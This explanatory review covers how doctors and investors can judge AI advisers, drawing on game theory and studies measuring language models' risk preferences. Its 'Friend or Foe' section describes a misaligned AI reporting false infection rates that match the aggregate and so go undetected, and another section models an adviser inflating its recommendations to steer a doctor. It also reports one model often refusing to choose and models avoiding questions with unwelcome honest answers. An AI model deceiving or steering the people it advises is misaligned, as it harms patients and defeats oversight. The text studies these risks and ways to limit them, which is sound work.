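Reported probabilities would distinguish the two advisers, since one reports 0.30 for a patient and the other 0.63. Patient outcomes would then show which is right. Outcomes alone don't help, because both advisers recommend treating the same patients, unless the advisers learn from them. Feedback would then remove the overestimate and raise that adviser's cut-off to 0.5. Tasks with known odds can also work. If both advisers are told that a hypothetical patient has a 30% chance of infection, the calibrated adviser recommends treatment and the other, if it accepts that figure, does not.

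Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, a reward function scores outcomes and a planner turns that reward into actions. The planner contains all the agent's mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour.

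The same recommendations could therefore come from an adviser that values good outcomes and chooses well, one that values bad outcomes and reliably chooses the worst action by its own standard, or one that values nothing and follows a fixed rule. Observing more recommendations doesn't help, because the result already assumes that the adviser's behaviour is fully known. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They argue that a pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the reasonable pair, and that some absurd pairs are simpler. Their simplicity argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

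Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that infer what people want, where a wrong reward function could be disastrous. A doctor who only wants to predict an AI adviser's next recommendation is in a better position, because every pairing of aims and decision method that fits the adviser's behaviour predicts the same recommendation. She has more difficulty if she wants to know what the adviser would do with different instructions, or whether it has the patient's interests at heart. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that answering such questions requires assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. For example, using tasks with known odds to infer an adviser's risk preferences requires assuming that it takes the odds at face value.

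### Advice from an adviser with a different aim

A decision maker may know that an adviser's objective, meaning what its recommendations in effect promote, differs from her own. Suppose a doctor is choosing the dose of a drug, and the best dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 mg. Only the adviser knows the best dose. The doctor wants to give exactly that dose, while the adviser wants her to give 5 mg more, perhaps because its developer profits from sales. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the dose given and their own target.

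If the doctor believed exact reports, the adviser would add 5 mg to each. If she expected this and subtracted 5 mg, the adviser would add 10 mg, and no exact report could stay credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this kind of communication, called cheap talk, in which the messages themselves don't affect either side's payoff. It shows that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the adviser in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

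Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the formulas for this case. If the bias is b, as a fraction of the whole range, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The largest possible number of intervals is

N = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A bias of 5 mg is 1/20 of the range and allows three messages:

| Message | Best dose lies in | Dose the doctor gives |
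|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13.3 mg | 6.7 mg |
| Medium | 13.3 to 46.7 mg | 30 mg |
| High | 46.7 to 100 mg | 73.3 mg |

At 13.3 mg the adviser aims for 18.3 mg, which is equally far from 6.7 mg and 30 mg, so it has no reason to move the boundary. The message in the direction of the bias is the vaguest. If the bias is at least a quarter of the range, only one message is left and the doctor learns nothing.

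Under the three-message arrangement, the doctor's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 12.6 mg, compared with 28.9 mg without advice. The doctor and the adviser would both do better if the adviser could commit to exact, honest reports. The doctor would then make no error, and the dose would always be 5 mg from the adviser's target, which is closer than it typically is with three messages.

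Language models don't appear to behave this way. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the adviser's role and put the true number, the bias and the scoring rule in the prompt. They excluded one model from the pooled results because its answers were badly formatted. The others mostly stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 82% of the available information, compared with a theoretical maximum of 18% in equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory predicts, the newer reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, so they could use the strategy when prompted.

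A doctor who knew that an adviser behaved like this could subtract the bias and recover the exact dose. If she didn't know and took the number literally, she would be off by 5 mg, which is still a smaller error than in the equilibrium. But the experiment gave each model its bias as an explicit number. An adviser that acquired its objective in training may not exaggerate by a constant amount, and its prompt wouldn't state the amount.

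*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses an adviser that exploits literal trust. Suppose the doctor's own estimate is 30 mg, the adviser's target is 40 mg, and she gives her estimate and its recommendation equal weight. The adviser recommends 50 mg, and she settles on 40 mg. A second AI system doesn't protect her if the adviser can predict what it will recommend. If she always consults one that recommends 30 mg and gives all three numbers equal weight, the adviser recommends 60 mg and she again gives 40 mg. Consulting the second system unpredictably, half the time, helps slightly. The adviser's best recommendation is then about 53 mg, and she gives 37.7 mg with the second opinion or 41.5 mg without it. The model assumes that she gives the adviser the same weight however extreme its recommendation is, but a doctor who noticed that 60 mg was an odd dose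 would be harder to steer.

### When disclosing a bias hurts

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many situations both the adviser and the person advised do better when the adviser's bias stays hidden. The dosing model shows how this can happen.

Suppose the adviser aims either 25 mg too high or 25 mg too low, with equal probability, and only the adviser knows which. If disclosure reveals that it aims too high, the adviser can no longer communicate anything useful. The doctor might at first take "high" to mean a best dose above 50 mg, and so give 75 mg after "high" and 25 mg after "low". The adviser then prefers to say "high" whenever the best dose is above 25 mg. The doctor allows for this by giving 62.5 mg after "high" and 12.5 mg after "low", and the adviser lowers its cut-off to 12.5 mg. The cut-off keeps halving until the adviser says "high" for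 every patient. The doctor then ignores the advice and gives 50 mg, with a typical error of 28.9 mg.

If the bias stays hidden, "high" can remain credible and informative because the adviser might be biased downwards. An adviser that aims too high says "high" when the best dose is above 25 mg, and one that aims too low says it only when the best dose is above 75 mg. Averaging over the two, the doctor gives 68.75 mg after "high" and 31.25 mg after "low". Her typical error falls to 21.9 mg, and the dose is closer to the adviser's target on average. Li and Madarász also identify cases in which mandatory disclosure prevents meaningful communication.

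Disclosing an adviser's bias can harm the decision maker even when the adviser can prove what it knows. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), the adviser sometimes has no information and stays silent. A decision maker who knows that the adviser wants a high action suspects that silence hides bad news, so she chooses too low an action when the adviser knew nothing. Disclosure hurts her when the adviser's bias is small.

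These results depend on who knew about the bias beforehand. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), neither side has private information about the bias, and the decision maker can gain from public reports that change how much conflict the adviser faces. In the dosing model, if both sides know only that the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 50 mg, the adviser acts on the average of 25 mg and no useful advice is possible. A public report that reveals the bias makes exact advice possible half the time, when the bias is 0.

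The case against disclosure also depends on a doctor and an adviser both reasoning their way to the equilibrium. If the adviser just adds its bias to the truth, as the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test did, disclosure lets the doctor subtract it. Whether people respond to disclosed interests this way is an empirical question.

### An AI system that may be working against the user

The dosing model assumes that the conflict is mild and known. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI system whose objective may be the same as the user's or exactly the opposite, and the user can't tell which. They ask how much patient information a hospital should give the system.

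In their example, the hospital knows from past data that 40% of patients need a treatment. It gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating a patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated, so its threshold for treating is a 0.5 probability of need. The hospital gives the AI a new attribute that splits patients into two groups, containing 40% and 60% of them, and asks how common the need for treatment is in each. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, nobody in the larger group does, and the AI reports this. The hospital then treats only the smaller group and gains an average of 0.4 per patient across both groups.

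A misaligned AI can instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the overall rate, so the hospital can't detect the lie from its own data, which contain only that rate. The hospital then treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

Fudenberg and Liang call the 40/60 attribute the trust point, and giving the AI no new attribute the distrust point. A hedge point lies between them, and is an attribute that marks just under 20% of patients. The marked group is then the only one the AI can persuade the hospital to treat. To justify treating the other patients, who make up just over 80%, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which would put the overall rate above 40%.

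| Choice | Patients marked | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if probability of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The hospital's trade-off is simpler when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. If 30% need it and the hospital will accept mistreating at most 10%, it should choose attributes that mark no more than 10% of patients, either as one group or as several smaller ones. An AI can't make a case for treating the other 90%, because at least 45% of all patients would have to need treatment. In groups where between one and two thirds of patients need treatment, the hospital should hedge first where the rate is furthest from half. It can mark up to 30% of a group in which 65% need treatment, but only 4% of one in which 52% do, so hedging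 in the second group gives up nearly all the benefit.

The hospital can do better if it also knows limits on how informative an attribute could be. When up to a third of patients need treatment and the hospital's distrust of the AI is intermediate, Fudenberg and Liang recommend attributes that could identify a rare group who certainly need treatment but could never show that the remaining patients don't. Suppose that 30% need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The best attribute then marks about 16% of patients, and the hospital knows that at least 16% of any group will need treatment. An aligned AI raises the hospital's payoff by 0.16 per patient, while a misaligned one lowers it by only 0.11 because some of the patients it wrongly singles out need treatment anyway.

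This approach limits the damage without requiring anyone to discover the AI's aims, but the hospital must be able to choose attributes that mark groups of any size. A doctor whose AI system already reads the full record cannot make that choice. The false report would be hard to sustain, because once the hospital had treated the larger group and found that nobody benefited, it would have strong evidence against the AI. Fudenberg and Liang analyse a single round of decisions and leave repeated use and partial misalignment to future work. Most of the conflicts in this section are partial, so their worst case is best read as an upper limit on harm.

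### Showing a probability in place of a recommendation

A simpler remedy is for the adviser to report its probability and let the doctor apply her own threshold. If the probabilities are calibrated and evenly spread and her threshold is 0.7, she gains 0.45 per patient, the same as from an adviser that shared her threshold. She no longer has to know t, and another doctor with a threshold of 0.2 can use the same probability.

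Displaying a probability doesn't correct the adviser's mistakes, so the overestimating adviser would still report 0.63 for a patient whose risk is 0.30. It also doesn't protect against a hostile adviser, since the AI in Fudenberg and Liang's example reports false probabilities that average to the correct 40%. Checking infection rates separately for patients given high and low probabilities would catch both errors, but it requires outcomes for enough patients in each group. The doctor can also still count evidence twice if the probability includes evidence she already has.

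Another objection is that people may treat a probability as a recommendation anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that advice can change what a person prefers as well as what she believes. A doctor who leaves an infection untreated after an AI system recommended treatment may face an audit or a lawsuit. Even if she faces neither, she may feel worse about the harm from the infection because following the advice would have avoided it.

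They model this as an extra cost Δ for making an error against the recommendation. When the adviser says "treat", her threshold falls from C/(B + C) to

C/(B + C + Δ)

If a needless treatment loses 7 (C), treating an infected patient gains 3 (B) and Δ is 4, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.5. She will now treat a patient with a 60% chance of infection, which she would think wrong without the pressure. Knowing the adviser's threshold doesn't prevent this, because her own threshold has changed.

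The pressure makes her waste evidence that only she has. In extreme cases, she would do better without advice. Suppose she is right 90% of the time alone, the adviser is right 60% of the time, and she is so afraid of blame that she nearly always complies. Her accuracy will fall towards 60%.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a risk score has the same effect if the doctor reads a high score as a recommendation to treat. Suppose that the two errors are normally equally bad, but missing an infection feels three times as bad to her when the score is above 50%. Her threshold for treating those patients then falls from 50% to 25%. In one of their examples, the probability of infection is the average of the doctor's signal and the machine's, each between 0 and 1. If the machine's signal is 0.51, the displayed score is 50.5%, and she will treat every such patient, including those whose risk is 26%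 once she has examined them.

### Withholding advice

McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that the system should sometimes withhold its score, particularly when the score is in the middle of the range. In the same example, a doctor who sees no score treats when her own signal is above 0.5, although the best cut-off is 0.49, so she makes a small error instead of a large one. They prove that hiding a narrow band of scores around 50% improves decisions in this example, even though it gives the doctor less information.

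The benefit is largest because the pressure appears all at once when the score crosses 50%. If the fear of blame grew gradually with the score, it would be weak in the middle of the range, and hiding those scores would help less. The doctor must also understand that silence means the score was near 50%. A designer who disagrees with doctors about costs might welcome the pressure, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge, because it moves decisions towards the designer's preferred threshold. But the designer's preferences would then replace the doctor's without her agreement.

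Their model also shows that the best threshold for advice can differ from the best threshold for a decision. Suppose that a missed infection causes a loss of 4 and a needless treatment a loss of 1. The doctor and the machine each have an independent signal between 0 and 1, and the patient is infected if the two add up to at least 1. If the machine decided alone, it should treat when the probability of infection is at least 0.2. If it advises a doctor who uses its advice well and feels no pressure, it should recommend treatment only from 0.5, because this threshold divides its information most evenly. The doctor's expected loss is 0.40 without advice, 0.27 if the adviser uses 0.2 and 0.20 if it uses 0.5. If the adviser can also answer "don't know" in the middle third of cases, the loss falls to 0.13. The adviser shares the doctor's preferences exactly, so she would be wrong to infer from the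 0.5 threshold that it weighs both errors equally.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) develop this into a general model in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. In each case, the system either recommends an action or makes no recommendation, and the person either follows a recommendation or makes the decision she would have made without one. A recommendation is therefore valuable only where it changes her decision, and a designer should judge it by its effects in those cases.

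An experiment tested the idea with 1,083 people who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew each applicant's role, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. Together, these determined whether the applicant was good. Participants could see that all engineers were good, so one version of the algorithm ignored engineers when setting its recommendations.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
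|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best decision for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best decision for applicants who were not engineers | 81.6% |
| Best decision for all applicants, with silence for two personality types | 78.8% |
| Best decision for applicants who were not engineers, with silence for two personality types | 80.1% |

The version that ignored engineers recommended against hiring one personality type even though at least half of the applicants with that type were good. This would have been a mistake as a final decision, but it worked as advice because participants often overruled it for engineers and used it for everyone else. Withholding some recommendations helped when the recommendations took all applicants into account. It had no detectable benefit when they already ignored engineers, although it would have helped a perfectly rational user. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people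 make worse decisions when the rules are more complicated.

Unlike a doctor, participants saw a chart of how role and personality determined quality, and the exact rule that linked each personality type to a recommendation. Without that rule, someone could easily take "don't hire" as the algorithm's judgement of the applicant and reject a good engineer. The designers also knew in advance which cases people would handle well alone. In other settings, designers would have to measure this, and people may respond differently once the recommendations change. A doctor who receives such advice needs to know whether its designer meant it as the best decision or as a supplement to her own judgement, because the advice would be worded "treat" in both cases.

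## Risk preferences measured from AI systems' choices

Nobody chooses a language model's decision rule the way designers choose a hiring algorithm's, so there is no rule to publish, and people have to infer the model's risk preference from its choices. The usual method is to offer the model gambles with stated odds. If the model uses those odds, mistaken probabilities can't explain its choices.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Seven are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters. The other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed, so outsiders can only send them questions. They range from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In the main experiment, every model had to answer immediately with a single letter.

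### Logits, temperature and a number for risk aversion

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. When τ is near zero, the model almost always produces the token with the highest logit, and as τ rises, the tokens' probabilities become more equal.

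Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe how people choose between options. For them, u is the utility of an option, which they have to infer from people's choices. Researchers can read u directly from an open-weight model, so Buchanan and Foster treat the logits of "A" and "B" as the utilities of the two portfolios. A logit also reflects anything else that makes the letter "A" likely, such as a tendency to pick the first option, so this interpretation needs testing.

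Each portfolio has an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. Seventeen returns from 2% to 18% and ten deviations from 10% to 55% give 170 portfolios. Buchanan and Foster assume that a return of x per cent has a utility of x − βx². The average of x² is σ² + μ², so a portfolio's expected utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A chooser with β = 0 looks only at the expected return, and one with a higher β gives up more return to avoid risk.

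Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. The quantity σ² + μ², which β penalises, is 125 for A and 1,744 for B. B's return is 7 points higher and its penalised quantity is 1,619 higher, so the two portfolios are equally good when β is 7/1,619, or about 0.0043. The least risk-averse of the twelve models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, has an estimated β of 0.0031 and favours B. The most risk-averse, Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B, has an estimated β of 0.0114 and favours A. An investor who left this decision to a model would get the cautious portfolio or the risky one depending on which model she used.

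For a smaller risk, such as moving from A to a portfolio with a deviation of 20%, a chooser with Qwen's β would want an expected return of about 5.9%, and one with Ministral's β would want about 9.1%.

To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster fit the difference between the two logits to

u_A − u_B = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ², and κ measures how strongly utility affects the answer. For Qwen 3 8B, an extra point of return raises the logit by 0.31 and an extra unit of R lowers it by 0.00095. The ratio of the two is β. Closed models don't reveal their logits, so Buchanan and Foster put each of 400 menus to them 20 times in each order and estimated the same quantities from how often they answered "A".

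A model can have a clear risk preference (β) and still choose erratically if κ is small. One extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of an answer by 4.4 for Google's Gemma 4 31B but by only 1.04 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 1, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 8B picks portfolio B about 65% of the time and Ministral picks portfolio A about 75% of the time. Halving the temperature would raise Qwen's figure to 78%, because a lower temperature makes a model follow its preference more reliably without changing β.

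All twelve estimates of β are positive, so every model was risk-averse in this task.

### Position and irrelevant options

A measured preference should not depend on features of the question that don't affect the outcome. Buchanan and Foster tested this in several ways. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model always gave it the higher probability. If a model ranked portfolio A above B and B above C, it also nearly always ranked A above C. Eleven models did so in at least 95% of the relevant cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%.

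The order of the options had a much larger effect. When the same portfolio was shown as both A and B, most of the models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster correct for this by showing each menu twice, with the labels swapped the second time. A bonus for the first position adds the same amount to the logit gap both times, while the difference in utility changes sign. Subtracting one gap from the other and halving the result therefore removes the bonus and leaves the effect of utility.

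In the seven open-weight models, position never decided the answer when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. But it decided 14% of the menus that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the formula rated the two portfolios equally. These results, from the paper's appendix, contradict its argument that the position effect has no economic consequence because it decides the answer only when the portfolios are identical.

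On the menu with portfolios A and B, for example, Qwen 3 14B favours the risky portfolio by about 1.05 logits, according to its corrected β. But it also favours whichever option comes first, by about 1.38 logits on average. So it usually picks the first portfolio listed, 58% of the time when that is the cautious one and 92% of the time when it is the risky one. The corrected estimate describes the two orders together fairly well, but a user who asks once sees only one of them.

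Divided by κ, the average position bonus is worth between 0.4 and 4.5 percentage points of expected return, depending on the model. (Gemma 4, at the low end, favours the second option.)

The last test added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, such as one offering 3% with a deviation of 50%. Nobody has a reason to choose it, so adding it should not change the odds of choosing A over B. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, and the models' scores range from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, which would turn an even split into 94 to 6, while a score of 0.92 would turn it into 54 to 46.

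This index partly measures how decisive a model is. When Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models to have a κ of 1, 2 and 4, the scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. Dividing the change in log-odds by κ, which roughly converts it into utility, reverses the order of the highest- and lowest-scoring models. On that measure, the useless option moves Gemma 4 by the equivalent of about 1.8 points of return and Llama 3.1 8B by about 4.2. The low scores are still a practical problem, since a user who adds a bad idea to a list of options may get a different recommendation about the good ones.

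### Wording and reasoning

Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with two other wordings of the same question. One was a compact table and the other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". For four models they also tried a prompt that asked for an explanation before the answer. The estimates of β were:

| Model | Main wording | Compact table | Neutral synonyms | Explanation first |
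|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse of the four models with the main wording and favours the 5% portfolio, but with the compact table it is almost indifferent to risk and favours the 12% portfolio. Ministral goes from strongly preferring the cautious portfolio to having no preference, because its β with the compact table, 0.0043, is the break-even value. Qwen hardly changes. The standard errors are small, so chance doesn't explain the differences, but they describe uncertainty about β for a single wording and don't cover variation between wordings.

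Asking for reasoning lowered β in two models and raised it in the other two, with no simple pattern of convergence. It increased the position effect in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average bonus for the first option rose from the equivalent of 4.5 points of return to about 14.

Buchanan and Foster say that they measure a default, the preference a model brings to a question before it reasons and when its instructions leave the trade-off open. This description is careful, but the table suggests making it narrower still, because each number applies to one version of a model and one wording, averaged over the order of the options. Calling that number "the model's risk preference" does little harm for Qwen 3 8B, but the experiments didn't find such a preference in Llama 3.1 8B.

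### The assumed formula

Any β also depends on the formula used to estimate it. The quadratic utility explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps, partly because Buchanan and Foster chose menus with large and varied differences. On randomly chosen menus, it explains 48% to 71%, although β barely changes.

The fit for closed models is measured differently, by pseudo-R², which is usually lower for an equally good fit, so their scores can be compared reliably only with each other. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite score between 0.75 and 0.89, Claude 4.5 Haiku scores 0.63, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores 0.43. Sonnet ranked portfolios with perfect consistency, so it probably didn't choose at random despite the poor fit. It may have followed another rule that the formula doesn't capture, in which case its β of 0.005 describes it badly.

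In prospect theory, people can weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and misjudge probabilities. The theory best fitted the choices of eight of the nine language models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). The models weighted losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as gains, compared with about 2 times in people. A user who assumed that a model dislikes losses as much as people do would therefore expect more caution than most of these models show.

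### Setting a risk attitude by fine-tuning

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether they could give a model a chosen β. They used Llama 3.1 8B, whose default β had been unstable, with targets of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap of a chooser with the target β and adjusted the model's parameters to bring its gap closer to that value. They also penalised the model for favouring a position, answering with anything other than the offered letters, or changing its odds when a useless option appeared.

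On new menus, the two models had estimated β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but intervals calculated from their own standard errors contain neither target. The differences between the estimates and the targets are too small to matter to an investor. Each model took less than three hours to train.

An earlier version without the extra penalties also reached both targets almost exactly. But it scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the test with the useless option, compared with 0.95 and 0.80 for the final models, so a developer who checked only β would have missed the problem.

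This lets a developer give a language model a risk attitude that someone has deliberately chosen and could disclose, which the model would otherwise lack. The evidence covers one small model answering one kind of question. Buchanan and Foster tested the result on new portfolios in the same format, so their test doesn't show that the model would be as cautious when writing a paragraph of advice about someone's pension.

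### Newer models

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, provides the best estimates for models released since mid-2026. Its basic gamble pays 20 tokens (game points, not text tokens) or nothing, with equal probability. The model chooses between the gamble and a sure amount, which varies from 5 to 15. The amount at which it switches to the sure amount is its certainty equivalent. A model that compared only average payoffs and took the sure amount in a tie would switch at about 9.5.

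OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards the risk-neutral value, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and their answers have become less sensitive to wording. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes occurred because newer models calculate the expected value and report the better option. In support of this, earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when they were prompted to reason first or shown all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

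According to the stability figures in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Claude Opus 5's answers varied the most among the four newest models, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. Its certainty equivalent moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

Even the steady models are not always risk-neutral. In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average amount, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up nothing in exchange for a sure payment when the average was $10, but about 8% when it was $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount rose from 10% to 24%, so it would take a sure $7.6 million over a gamble that paid $10 million on average. Qwen 3 8B,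 which was risk-averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every amount.

Some models also choose differently depending on who gets the payoff. These are the certainty equivalents for the game with tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
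| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

The middle column is the most relevant to users because advice is for someone else. A user who asked Kimi K3 what it would choose for itself would conclude that it is risk-neutral, and then receive cautious advice. That caution may suit her, because people tend to be risk-averse, but it would be based on a guess about people in general.

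In realistic scenarios, models stayed cautious under every rewording when the bad outcome set off a stated and irreversible consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Rewording changed their answers much more when the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively propose that answers are stable when the scenario points to a single rule, whether to maximise the average or never to cross a limit.

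### Choices with consequences

A model's choice between lotteries has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, since a model's stated preferences may differ from what it does. The study did not measure risk preferences, but it bears on whether a model's choices are consistent enough to count as preferences. More capable models had stronger preferences and ranked the tasks more consistently, but several models still had large position biases.

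All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The pooled estimate implies that a model choosing between such a question and a comfortable one that is otherwise the same would pick the uncomfortable one only about 14% of the time. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements were also unpopular. An adviser usually can't pick its questions, so these choices don't show that its answers are distorted, but they are a reason to study advice directly.

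### Risk attitude in financial advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and ask it how much to spend and how to invest. GPT-5.2 answered, and a smaller model turned its advice into dollar amounts. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from the age of 22. For each year's advice, they used a prompt written by a participant of similar age, income and employment and filled in the simulated person's own figures.

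The recommended share of savings in stocks averaged about 65% and declined after the age of 45. To summarise the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the preferences that would lead a rational saver in a standard economic model to make similar choices. The best match had a relative risk aversion of 5.3, which measures how much someone dislikes proportional changes in spending. A person with this value would accept a guaranteed spending cut of up to about 9.5% to avoid a coin toss between spending 20% more and 20% less.

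That number varied little. It was 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. A detailed prompt written by the researchers brought GPT-5.2 to 4.7, which lowers the acceptable cut only to about 8.6%. But the same calculation implausibly implied that savers value next year's spending more than this year's, and it could not reproduce the low stock shares that the model recommended to people between 25 and 45. The risk aversion estimate is therefore the best summary within a framework that the advice only partly follows.

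The advice also departs from that framework on rebalancing. A saver with these preferences would sell some stocks after prices rise, to return to the intended share. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left existing holdings alone, so the share in stocks drifted almost one for one with past returns. The risk a simulated person carried therefore depended partly on how the market had performed.

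Individual advice also varied with who asked. Prompts by women led to an average stock share over ages 22 to 60 that was 2.9 percentage points lower than for prompts by men, and to about $60,000 less wealth at 60. People who got a question wrong on a financial literacy test were advised to hold 1.6 percentage points less in stocks. People who had not used AI for financial advice before ended up with about $100,000 less, almost entirely because the model advised them to save less.

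Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of the gender label. In a single year, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 1.5 percentage points lower for prompts written by women and labeled female than for prompts written by men and labeled male. The content of the prompt accounted for 0.96 points of this difference and the label for 0.54. Labels for race had no detectable effect.

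For any one person, random variation between answers changes the recommended stock share more than the gender label does. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and converting the recommendations into numbers explains only a small part of that. On savings of $100,000, this is $6,500, compared with $540 for the gender label. A woman who asked once could not detect the difference in treatment, even though it adds up across millions of users.

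Some of the variation is what a good adviser should produce. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found that the models generally took stated risk preferences and other characteristics into account. A user can therefore influence the risk preferences reflected in the advice by stating her own. If she doesn't state them, the model infers them from whatever else she wrote.

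### From lotteries to advice

GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral over a few tokens, while the advice of GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation, implied substantial risk aversion. The two results are compatible, because even a very risk-averse person looks risk-neutral when the stakes are small. Someone with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 5.3 would give up only about 26 cents to avoid an even chance of $200 or nothing. A test with small stakes can't distinguish her from someone who is risk-neutral about large sums too. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise warn that answers to lotteries may not predict what models do in realistic tasks.

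The gap is wider in medicine because β doesn't measure how an adviser weighs a missed infection against an unnecessary treatment. Many medical decisions also depend on the risk of rare disasters, which equal-odds gambles leave out.

A doctor could still use the method by varying a hypothetical patient's stated chance of infection from 5% to 95% to find where the AI's recommendation switches. The lottery studies suggest that she should use the same wording and reasoning setting that she uses at work, describe the consequences as they would appear in a real case, repeat each question, and swap the order of "treat" and "don't treat".

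Swapping the order of the options could change the measured threshold a great deal. Suppose that the model's true threshold for treating is a 20% chance of infection, that each unit of log-odds of infection adds one logit to "treat", and that being listed first adds half a logit to an option. The model would then switch to "treat" at a 13% chance of infection when "treat" is listed first and at 29% when it is listed second. A doctor who tried only one order would therefore estimate the threshold too low if her template listed "treat" first, and too high if it listed "treat" second.

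The test still wouldn't show how the model estimates probabilities, since she supplies the probabilities herself. It would also apply only to the version she tested. The steady figures from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Terra suggest that some advice changes little between versions, but the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that she can't count on advice staying the same. If the vendor replaces the model without telling her, she won't know that she needs to repeat the test.

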